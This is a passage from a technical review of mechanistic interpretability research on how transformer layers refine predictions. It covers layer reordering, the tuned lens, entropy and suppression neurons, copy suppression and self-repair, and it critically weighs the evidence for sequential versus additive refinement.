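The error may be large for a single image, but it must average to zero over all images. What each later layer adds to a feature must therefore also average to zero.

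They tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network with four such groups. In the first three groups, the average error was close to zero, and its spread shrank from layer to layer. In the last group, the estimates were too low on average.

But the condition is easy to meet. A layer that replaced a feature for roundness with a feature for redness would meet it if both had the same average. The shrinking spread is also weak evidence if the target is the value at the end of the group, because any series of additions ends there. With four unrelated random additions of equal size, the typical distance from the end point after three additions is half what it was at the start.

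### Testing contributions against the gradient

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, derived a more specific prediction. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, when the final classifier runs on the stream $h$. If the contributions are small, the loss at the end of the network is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_s) + \sum_{l=s+1}^{L} c_l\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_{l-1})}{\partial h_{l-1}}$$

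Training lowers the loss, so it should make the terms of this sum negative. Each contribution should therefore point at least partly against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The test is the cosine between the two:

$$\cos_l = \frac{c_l\cdot g_l}{\lVert c_l\rVert\,\lVert g_l\rVert},\qquad g_l=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{l-1}}$$

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured this cosine in four residual networks with 10 to 54 blocks, trained to classify small photographs. The average cosine was negative for every block, and more strongly negative for later ones. They also attached the final classifier directly after each block in the last part of the network, so that no later block could affect the gradient. The cosine stayed negative, which suggests that these blocks improved the prediction directly, without relying on later blocks.

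The alignment was weak. For the last of the 54 blocks, the cosine between the block's contribution and the gradient was about −0.1. This is well beyond chance, since unrelated vectors of the same size (4,096 entries) typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. But only about 1% of the contribution's squared length lies along the gradient, and the test does not show what the rest does.

Other measurements showed that early and late blocks behave differently. In two of the networks, the first block added a vector up to twice as long as its input, and removing that block severely damaged performance. Later blocks made much smaller changes, and removing most of them had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the first few blocks build a representation and the later ones refine it.

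They also pointed out that a truly iterative procedure applies the same function repeatedly, so they tested running the last of the 54 blocks 20 more times. The activations exploded until they scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on borderline test images, where a change in probability of less than ten percentage points would flip the answer. There were only about 51 such images, so the gain was about five more correct answers, and the loss on the whole test set increased.

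### Two claims that share a name

A negative cosine does not show that a layer responded to the current error. Any small addition that improves the prediction has a negative cosine, even if the layer would have added the same vector regardless of its input. The result is therefore consistent with both sequential refinement, in which each layer responds to the remaining error, and additive refinement, in which the layers' corrections are nearly independent of one another.

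In a small example of what each version predicts when an experimenter rearranges the layers, the correct value is 10 and the estimate starts at 0. In the sequential network, each of three layers adds half of the remaining error, so the layers add 5, 2.5 and 1.25. In the additive network, the layers add these same amounts regardless of their input.

| Change to the network | Sequential | Additive |
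|---|---|---|
| None | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Skip the first layer | 7.50 | 3.75 |
| Reverse the order | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Run all three in parallel and add their contributions | 15.00 | 8.75 |
| Run all three in parallel and average their contributions | 5.00 | 2.92 |
| Repeat the averaged step three times | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Run the second layer three times, without the others | 8.75 | 7.50 |

Skipping the first layer raises the sequential network's final error by only 1.25, because the other two layers respond to the larger error they receive. In the additive network, the error rises by the full 5. Running the layers in parallel and adding their contributions doesn't change the additive network's output, but it makes the sequential network overshoot because all three layers correct the same error.

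Reversing the layers is harmless in both columns only because the sequential layers all follow the same rule. If one layer's correction requires another layer's result, the order matters. Greff and colleagues allowed for this, writing that a network could come to depend on a particular order of refinements. Damage from reordering is therefore evidence against the additive version and against a sequential version with interchangeable layers.

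### Rearranging the middle layers of a transformer

Sun, Pickett and colleagues ran most of these experiments on trained transformers in *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024). The title compares layers to painters on an assembly line, each adding a few strokes to a canvas. The main models were Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, a 24-layer model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They didn't change the models' weights, except for some fine-tuning that is part of BERT's standard tests and let it adapt to the new arrangement of layers.

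In each experiment, they left the first and last layers alone and rearranged a block of middle layers, making the block larger step by step. They tested Llama on five benchmarks: science questions (ARC), maths word problems (GSM8K), common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande) and word prediction (LAMBADA). They scaled each score so that 0 matched guessing and 1 matched the intact model, then took the median. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful.

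| What happened to the middle layers | Result | Version it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Run in parallel and averaged, with the step repeated three times | Least damage in both models | Either |
| Run in random order (average of ten orders) | Gradual decline | Mostly additive |
| Run in reverse order | Gradual decline, somewhat worse than random order | Additive, with some dependence on order |
| Run in parallel and averaged once | Gradual decline, except on GSM8K | Unclear, because averaging shrinks the contributions |
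| Skipped | Larger decline | Either |
| Replaced by copies of the centre layer | Rapid fall to the level of guessing | Against identical, interchangeable layers |

Running the middle layers in reverse order gave better results than skipping them, even though each reversed layer received a stream that it never encountered in training. Much of what a middle layer contributes must therefore be useful even when the layers before it have changed, as the additive version predicts.

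The additive version also predicts that reordering layers causes no loss, but it did cause one. The gap between random and reverse order suggests that part of the loss comes from broken dependencies between layers. Reversing ten layers puts all 45 pairs in the wrong order, while a random order keeps about half of them right. If layers did not depend on their predecessors, the two orders should do equally well.

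The parallel experiment is a weaker test than it appears because Sun and colleagues averaged the layers' outputs instead of adding their contributions. With ten layers in parallel, each contribution enters the stream at a tenth of its normal size. Even a perfectly additive model would do worse under this change, as the 2.92 in the small example shows. Sun and colleagues call it curious that running layers in parallel did worse than reversing them, but the shrinkage could explain it. Ten averaged layers also need ten passes to add up to their normal total, which could explain why repeating the averaged step helped and why the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers.

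Sun and colleagues found that repeating the centre layer did more harm than skipping the whole block, and they conclude that the middle layers perform different functions. Repeating the layer also made the streams at successive depths diverge, which resembles the exploding activations in Jastrzębski and colleagues' experiment. Sun and colleagues did not scale down the repeated layer's output, so some of the damage may come from adding too much in one direction.

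When Sun and colleagues skipped the same share of layers in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, performance fell at similar rates. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. So the middle layers are closer to additive in some models than in others.

### Why mathematics suffered most

Scores on GSM8K and ARC fell most under most of the changes, including skipping layers, reversing their order and running them in parallel. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than tasks such as HellaSwag do. In one example, Llama with a few middle layers running in parallel set up a shopping problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, calculating three times $16.50 as $50.50 and three times $42 as $142. These errors would fit a calculation in which one layer uses another's intermediate result.

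The scores are weaker evidence for this than the example. Skipping layers also lowered scores on these two benchmarks most, so they may be more sensitive to any kind of damage. In GSM8K, the model writes out its working, and one wrong number can make the answer wrong. If the damage left each of 100 necessary tokens correct 98% of the time, only 13% of the answers would be entirely correct. In HellaSwag, the model only chooses between given endings. But ARC is also multiple choice, so accumulating errors can't explain its decline.

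An experimenter could isolate the effect of layer order by first finding a reversal and a skip that lower scores equally on an easier task. If reversing ten layers and skipping five lowered HellaSwag scores by the same amount, but reversing lowered GSM8K scores more, the difference would point to order.

### Averaging over similar layers

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) studied this question by looking at the effect of adding more layers. They compared three ways a model could use depth. Its layers could build increasingly abstract features, follow a smooth path in small steps, or make many noisy estimates of the same overall change, with the errors in those estimates partly canceling. The smooth path is a form of the sequential version, and the noisy estimates are a form of the additive one.

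In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the residual stream by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by similar small angles. This even pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle per middle layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so deeper models divided the change into smaller steps. If the extra layers had instead added new levels of abstraction, models of different depths should have had similar early layers, followed by additional ones in the deeper models.

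To separate the two remaining possibilities, Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 results from models in the Chinchilla study:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{k_m}{m^{\alpha}} + \frac{k_L}{L^{\beta}} + \frac{k_D}{D^{\gamma}} + k_0$$

Here $m$ is the width of the stream, $L$ is the number of layers, and $D$ is the amount of training data. The exponent for depth, $\beta$, was 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

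If $L$ layers make estimates with independent errors, the error of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. Near the best prediction, the loss rises with the square of the error, so averaging predicts that the excess loss falls as $1/L$, an exponent of 1. For a smooth path with independent errors at each step, the predicted exponent is 3 once training has converged. Both predictions held in small residual networks without attention that learned to imitate a 128-layer network. The exponent was about 1 when each layer of the imitated network had its own random weights, and rose to 3 when all its layers shared the same weights.

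But the shared-weights case also gave an exponent near 1 early in training, and for longer when the target outputs were sharply peaked. A language model's predictions are often sharply peaked, and its training may end before the loss has stopped falling, so an exponent near 1 doesn't rule out a smooth path. Liu and colleagues also rely on the angle between neighbouring layers' contributions. This angle should be small on a smooth path, but it was large in Pythia, as it was in the small networks that averaged.

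That angle is compatible with layers that do unrelated things, but also with layers that average out their errors in estimating the same thing. Suppose that each layer's contribution consists of a shared part of length 1 and an independent error of length 3, so that any two contributions have a cosine of 0.1. Over 16 layers, the shared parts add up to 16 and the errors to about 12. If one layer's contribution is repeated 16 times instead, the errors add up to 48. Copying a layer can therefore be very harmful even when all the layers estimate the same thing, which weakens Sun and colleagues' inference that the middle layers must have different functions.

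Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same results, since they did not derive the formula from first principles.

### Early guesses and later replacements

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe the estimate as a provisional prediction of the next token, which each layer updates. When they decoded the residual stream with the tuned lens, the predictions tended to converge smoothly on the final one.

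Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the same lens to ask what the early predictions are. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on passages from Wikipedia cut off at random points. They call the resulting account "Guess-then-Refine". After the first layer of Pythia, one of the ten most common tokens came top more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% of the time in the final predictions. Most of these early favourites did not last:

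- About 80% of the top predictions from the ten most common tokens had changed by the final layer.
- Among top predictions from outside the thousand most common tokens, the share was almost 100%.

Gupta and colleagues then looked at three kinds of task. In the first, the model had to choose from fixed answers, such as the letters A to D or "positive" and "negative". The valid options rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the network, and their order changed in the second half. For sentiment questions, Pythia favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

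The second task was recalling facts. In Pythia, single-token answers first became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 15 on average. For three-token answers, the first token did so at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. The second and third tokens are easier to predict because the start of the answer is already in the input. The gap between single-token and three-token answers is harder to interpret, since common words tend to be single tokens. This gap also disappeared when the model recalled a wrong fact.

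The third comparison was between kinds of word. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 in Pythia and Llama 3, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Part of this difference is automatic, because a lens that ranks "the" first in early layers whatever the text will be right early whenever "the" is the answer. Gupta and colleagues reduced this problem by also recording the layer at which a token entered the top ranks for the last time, and they found a similar difference.

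### Whether the model holds the early guesses

The frequent words could come from the tuned lens rather than the model. If an early stream contained nothing useful, the lens could do no better than use its constant vector to produce the model's average prediction, which favours common words. The logit lens has no fitted constant, and in early layers it mostly gives rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute the rare tokens to the logit lens's known unreliability in early layers.

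As one control, they averaged the probability that the tuned lens gives each token over many passages and compared it with the same average for the model's final predictions. The two were close, so the lens does not exaggerate common words overall. But this does not answer the objection, because a lens that ignored the stream and always produced the model's average prediction would match that average exactly. The control is similar to Greff and colleagues' condition that early estimates be correct on average, and it has the same weakness.

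Their other control is better. They retrained the lens with the influence of "the" reduced a thousandfold, to about that of a much rarer word. In Pythia, "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers, so the lens's training alone is unlikely to explain this. The control involved only one token, though. It shows that the stream contains information from which a fitted map can produce "the", but later layers may not use that information as a guess.

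Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information the lens reads. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output, then removed each one from the model's stream. The directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia 160M, they swapped in values from other texts and compared how the lens's prediction and the model's prediction changed. The two changes agreed better in later layers, so the evidence that the model uses this information is weakest for the early layers, where Gupta and colleagues locate the guesses. Some of this trend is inevitable, because fewer layers remain after a later layer to alter the result.

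Gupta and colleagues' strongest evidence about processing comes from an intervention rather than a lens. They copied the stream at the answer position from a run on a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. The set of possible answers is therefore fixed in the stream at that position by some middle layer, and later layers determine which one the model gives. In Llama 3 8B, the tuned lens mispredicted where this change occurs, partly because it also ranked "neutral" highly, which was not an option.

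The two stages happen in sequence, but the first doesn't refine a guess. Before the change, the later layers could discard the copied stream's contents and find the right options in the prompt. If the model had been making small corrections to one estimate, it should have kept some trace of the sentiment answers.

### Which layers refine, and in which sense

Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may combine sequential and additive processing by forming groups with different functions and averaging their outputs within each group. To illustrate this, they gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the landmark's name, and then restored the residual stream from the uncorrupted run at one position and layer at a time. Restoring it could bring back the answer "Seattle" in two separate groups of layers, an earlier one at the name and a later one at the end of the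 prompt. The later group depends on the earlier one, so the order of the groups matters even if the order within them hardly does. However, restoring the stream brings back everything written to it up to that point, so the experiment can't show that the layers inside a group average their outputs.

On this evidence, the first few layers do not refine an estimate in either sense. They change the stream greatly, the model does not work without them, and there is little sign that their output contains a prediction that later layers correct. The middle layers fit the additive version better because they remain useful when reordered, but arithmetic and multi-step tasks probably depend on some of them running in order. Kim and Lim also found that neighbouring layers depend strongly on each other, which rules out full independence.

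The additive version fits best in the upper layers, excluding the last few, where skipping a layer of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on later layers. Predictions decoded from this region also agree best with the model's behavior under intervention. The last layer or two, however, rotate the residual stream by a large angle, and removing them harmed Llama 2 much more than removing the layers just below them.

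## What the final layers write, and what they read first

The last layer or two change the residual stream far more than the layers just below them, so the end of the network must do more than make small corrections. To find out what late layers add, researchers have studied their individual MLP neurons and attention heads. Several of these write directly to the logits, but their output depends on what earlier layers have already predicted.

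### Neurons that raise or lower groups of tokens

A neuron is one entry of the vector between an MLP's two matrices. A neuron $i$ with activation $a_i$ adds $a_i w_i$ to the stream, where $w_i$ is its fixed output vector. Its direct effect on the logits is proportional to $a_i\,w_iW_U$, so the entries of $w_iW_U$ show which tokens' logits the neuron raises or lowers.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used the distribution of these numbers to identify three kinds of neuron. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small group of related tokens, such as years, and leave the rest almost unchanged. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a group, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, for example separating tokens that begin with a space from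 those that don't.

Let $x_t$ be the cosine between $w_i$ and the unembedding vector of token $t$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ over the vocabulary. The classification uses the variance $s^2$ and two further statistics:

$$\text{skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{x_t-\mu}{s}\right)^3\right],\qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{x_t-\mu}{s}\right)^4\right]$$

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme values (it is 3 for a bell curve), and the sign of the skew shows whether those values are high or low. The table gives idealised examples for a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

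| Kind of neuron | Effect on the tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on 100 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −1 on 100 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 on half the tokens, −1 on the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gurnee and colleagues calculated the statistics for five versions of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, each trained from a different random start. In all five, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. The results were largely the same in five Pythia models, which use separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so GPT-2's shared matrix probably doesn't explain the pattern.

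Output weights alone show what a neuron does only if its activation is positive. In models such as Llama and Qwen, the activation can be negative because the MLP multiplies it by a second number that can be negative. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) examined the neurons and attention channels (single entries of a head's output) that contributed most to predictions. Their activations were negative in 47% of cases in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 48% in Llama-3.2-1B, but never in GPT-2.

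Oskin then amplified individual components and checked whether the expected tokens moved in the expected direction. For components with negative activations, expectations based only on the output weights were right in 11% of cases in the Qwen model and 4% in the Llama model. Including the activation's sign raised the success rate over all components to 97% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In these models, a neuron with the weights of a prediction neuron can therefore act as a suppression neuron when its activation is negative.

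Gurnee and colleagues also found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token does belong to the group they suppress. They suggest that these neurons respond when the group is plausible but uncertain, and that many neurons with partly independent errors combine into a better-calibrated estimate. This would fit the additive version of refinement. However, the neurons might respond either to a prediction from earlier layers or to the evidence in the text behind that prediction, and we can't tell which from their activations.

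### Neurons that change the model's confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the 15th-largest weights in the model but the smallest variance in its effects on the logits. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights. When Gurnee and colleagues raised the neuron's activation, the scale of the final normalisation increased and the probabilities became more evenly spread, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. They call such neurons entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

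*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions almost to zero. As in the earlier two-entry example, adding a vector in one of those directions lengthens the stream and so shrinks all the logits together. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions.

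To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the loss over 25,600 tokens. They did this once with the final scale recomputed and once with it frozen. The neurons are in the last MLP, so replacing their activations affects no later layer, and any difference between the two results comes from the scale. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, freezing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it.

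Direct logit attribution freezes the scale, so it misses this part of the effect even though no later layer is involved.

Lowering a model's confidence can reduce its average loss. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and one leads by 4 logits, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. If an entropy neuron makes the stream 25% longer, the lead falls to 3.2 logits and the probability to 96.1%. This raises the loss by 0.02 when the leading token is correct and lowers it by 0.78 when it is wrong, so the average loss falls if the leading token is wrong more than about 2.7% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues observed this kind of trade-off for neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small.

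The same neuron also shows that a component that writes only at the end of the network can still depend on a much earlier layer. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 random sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. During the repeat, the model can copy the earlier text and becomes very confident. Capping the neuron's activation at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Its activation fell substantially when the researchers disabled an induction head in layer 5 (counting from 0), six layers earlier.

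They found entropy neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), a study of seven Pythia models, also claims in its title that the unembedding's weakest directions are important.

Stolfo and colleagues identified a second group, token frequency neurons, which change confidence through the logits. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text. One neuron in Pythia 410M brings the prediction closer to those frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This suggests that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

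### A head that lowers tokens already predicted

Attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the correct name's lead in the name task, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that it helps on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

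To find out which tokens the head attends to, they calculated its attention from the weights. The query input was a token's unembedding vector, which approximates what the stream contains when earlier layers predict that token. The key inputs were the first MLP's outputs for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of query tokens, the head attended most strongly to the same token among the keys.

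The head responds mainly to predictions of a token, rather than matching any two vectors that represent the same token. The match was much weaker when the query contained a token's input representation instead of a prediction of it. However, McDougall and colleagues note that this idealised input does not fully represent what the head receives in practice.

A second calculation tested what the head writes. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attended to the token, that token's logit was among the ten it lowered most.

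McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head except this mechanism. They kept only the part of its output that lowered the token it attended to, and only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the stream already predicted most strongly. Let $D$ be the average KL divergence between the model's ordinary predictions and those of an altered version. The share of the head's behaviour that the mechanism explains is

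$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced head}}}{D_{\text{head replaced by its average}}} = 76.9\%$$

The measure covers head 10.7's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of the head's effect on the loss. What the head writes still depends on which tokens earlier layers have predicted. The evidence comes from weights and ordinary text as well as from ablation, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of removing components.

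GPT-2 medium has similar heads, and McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form in Pythia, but they did not work out the mechanism in those models. Oskin looked for this kind of suppression in the total negative contributions to a token's logit and found no difference from a control token. This doesn't contradict the analysis of head 10.7, but it suggests that copy suppression is not a large part of the total negative contributions in the models Oskin tested.

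### What happens when an attention layer is missing

Late layers also change what they write when an earlier contribution disappears. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They took one attention sublayer at a time in their 32-layer Chinchilla model and replaced its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. For each later sublayer $j$, they compared the direct effect on the originally top-ranked token in the ordinary run, $d_j$, with the one in the altered run, $d'_j$. The compensation is the sum of the changes:

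$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_j (d'_j - d_j)$$

In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, attention sublayer 20 raised the top-ranked token much more after an earlier attention sublayer's output was removed, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. Some of the late MLPs, which normally lower that token, also lowered it less. The following numbers are invented, except that later layers repair about 70% of the loss, as McGrath and colleagues found for the middle layers.

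| Source of the token's logit | Ordinary run | Attention sublayer 18 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sublayer 18 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Attention sublayer 20 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Late MLPs | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Sum | +1.0 | +0.4 |

The altered sublayer normally adds 2.0 to the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.6. Over all 1,209 prompts, the compensation tracked the size of the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23, with 92% of the variance explained. Changes in attention contributed more to the compensation after ablations in early layers, while changes in MLPs provided almost all of it by layer 23.

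McGrath and colleagues trained their model without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain how the model copes with missing components.

The MLP response is the better evidence about normal processing. These MLPs lower the token's score in the ordinary run and lower it less when the attention sublayer no longer promotes the token, so they normally react to that sublayer's output. The increase in attention sublayer 20 appears only after the intervention. It may come from a backup that the original output normally keeps inactive, or it may be a reaction to the replacement vector, which came from an unrelated prompt.

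In the name task, attention heads respond in both ways. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three heads that copy the correct name, head 10.7 and a similar head in layer 11 had less to suppress, and this accounted for 39% of the repair. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which attended more to the name and began to copy it. Removing only the name's unembedding direction from the backup heads' input usually changed their contributions little, so they seem to respond to something other than the prediction itself.

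### How much of the repair comes from normalisation

Some of the repair happens without any layer changing its output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes experiments that replaced a single attention head's output with its output on unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, for example, they did this on a million tokens of the model's training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is 0.3.

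Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some repair. Each layer's attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel in this model, so only the final normalisation came after those heads and could have compensated for their removal.

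Let $S$ be the final scale in the ordinary run and $S'$ the scale after the change. If no later component responds, the correct token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a useful head usually shortens the stream, so $S/S'$ is slightly above 1 and the remaining logits grow. For a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a head that supplied 0.5, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has therefore repaired 0.29, or 58% of the lost effect.

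Much of this repair disappears if we measure the correct token's lead over a close rival. If the rival's logit was 13 and the head did not affect it, the lead falls from 2 to 1.02 × 1.5 = 1.53. That is a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.50, so only 6% is repaired. The scale change also raises the rival's logit, so a large repair of one logit may barely help the model predict the right token.

Rushing and Nanda estimate normalisation's contribution at about 30%, but they describe this figure in two ways. Where they explain the calculation, it is a share of the head's direct effect, averaged over tokens after capping each value between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they call it a share of the self-repair. The difference matters because if later components and normalisation together repaired 60% of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be half of the repair. They advise treating the number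 as an indication that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

Part of the remaining repair comes from neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less when it is missing. In over 40% of the cases examined for one head in layer 30 of Llama 7B, the most effective of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons repaired at least 10% of the head's direct effect by itself. The most effective neuron varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most effective on more than 16% of the tokens with the strongest repair.

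Rushing and Nanda connect self-repair to the sequential version of iterative refinement, in which a later layer does whatever work remains. As further evidence, they added some heads' outputs back into the streams those heads read. Some heads then contributed less, as if the task were already done, while others contributed more. As counterevidence, they report that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups, so only some components fit this description.

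### Why low influence does not establish independence

Late layers can write directly to the logits and still depend on what earlier layers wrote. Head 10.7, for example, writes mainly to the logits, but it would have little to write if earlier layers made no prediction.

An influence matrix can also miss such dependence, because the experimenter removes one layer at a time. Suppose ten layers each raise the logit of "love" by 1, and a later head lowers it by half the total, or 5. Skipping one of the ten layers changes the head's effect by only 10%, from 5 to 4.5, while skipping all ten reduces it to zero. The matrix would therefore contain ten weak entries, even though the head depends completely on those layers together. Entries for the head's whole layer would probably be smaller still, since they also include the outputs of its other heads and its MLP.

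Such responses can also be rare. McDougall and colleagues found that 5% of completions accounted for half of the loss reduction from head 10.7. The ten maths problems used to compute Llama's influence matrix may include few such cases.

The Hydra effect shows a similar pattern at the level of whole sublayers. McGrath and colleagues describe layers as loosely coupled because removing one attention sublayer usually affects only a few later ones. Yet the changes in those few sublayers restored most of the lost logit.

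A result from Oskin suggests the same thing. In a 12-layer model with GPT-2 small's basic design, a fixed linear map applied to the stream a layer receives could reproduce about three quarters of what the layer adds. This relation would not appear if the layers' outputs were independent of their inputs. The map describes a layer's dependence on the whole stream, and that dependence can be strong even if no single earlier layer matters much.

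The low entries for late layers in Llama 3.1 70B therefore suggest only that each late layer depends little on any one of the late layers before it. They don't show that late layers are independent, because each may still depend heavily on the prediction that many layers built up together.

### Writing the prediction or turning towards it

A token's direction is its vector in the unembedding matrix. The larger the residual stream's component along that direction, the higher the token's logit. Late layers could raise the logit by converting content already in the stream, or by adding a new component along the token's direction and leaving the rest in place.

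Suppose the stream has two entries, the second being the token's direction, and starts at (10, 0). A layer that adds (−10, 10) erases the old content and writes the prediction, which gives (0, 10). A layer that adds (0, 10) writes the prediction and keeps the old content, which gives (10, 10). Direct logit attribution gives both layers the same credit. The angle by which the stream changes doesn't reliably distinguish them either, because even the layer that erases nothing turns the stream by 45 degrees. The large angles in the last layers of Pythia-410M could therefore come from either kind of layer.

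Oskin states that the prediction reaches the token directions in the last few layers because those layers write it there, not because accumulated content turns onto them. This is a premise of *Through the Looking Glass* rather than a result, and Oskin cites separate work for it.

One of the paper's measurements is consistent with the claim. In the 12-layer model, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. If the final layers turned most of the accumulated content onto token directions, vectors written shortly before them should keep less of their direction. However, the model is small, and preservation fell again in the top layer, which may still convert some of the content.

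According to *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), the first layer sharply rotates the stream away from the current token's embedding and towards the representations the model uses for next-token predictions. A very small subset of the model's parameters could reproduce much of this rotation, while a random subset of the same size could not. A rough prediction based on the current token may therefore be present from the first layer, even if the final prediction appears late. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens mostly shows the next token only in about the last 8% of the layers, but this result doesn't establish whether those layers write the prediction or convert content already in the stream.

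Oskin also measured where direct contributions come from in newer models, including Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2. For each prediction, Oskin counted the neurons and attention channels with the largest positive contributions, taking enough of them to add up to 90% of the net contribution to the token's logit. Oskin then traced which components supplied their inputs, which supplied those components' inputs, and so on.

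| Model | Direct contributors in the last quarter of layers | Direct contributors per prediction | After tracing their inputs back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 67% | 81 | 984 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 55% | 215 | 3,224 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 92% | 75 | 3,483 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 80% | 158 | 3,726 |
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 356 | 11,114 |

The components that contribute directly to the prediction are mostly in late layers. In these five models, the set that also includes the components they draw on is 12 to 46 times as large. Removing this larger set changed the prediction in at least 97% of cases, while removing a random set of the same size changed it in at most 7%. This test doesn't show how much the earlier components matter, because it removes the direct contributors too.

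The number of direct contributors also depends on how Oskin counts them. Across the models in the paper, negative contributions typically add up to seven times the net total, so positive ones add up to eight times the net total. A few strong components can therefore reach 90% of the net total while supplying only about 11% of the positive contributions.

A stricter test keeps a small set of components at the predicting position, sets all others there to zero and lets the kept ones recompute their outputs. Across twelve models from other developers, the typical size of the smallest set the search found that reproduced the prediction ranged from 2 to 16 components. Depending on the model, 28% to 76% of the components in these sets were in the last quarter of the layers. The rest, at least 24%, were in earlier layers, where they could either write to the logits directly or provide input that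 the late components needed.

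## Where the change from feeding to writing falls

Late components write much of the prediction but depend on many earlier ones, so no single layer cleanly separates feeding later layers from writing the prediction. Researchers have still proposed boundaries, ranging from about half to more than nine-tenths of a model's depth. Some of this spread comes from real differences between models, and some from the choice of measurement.

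### Four stages

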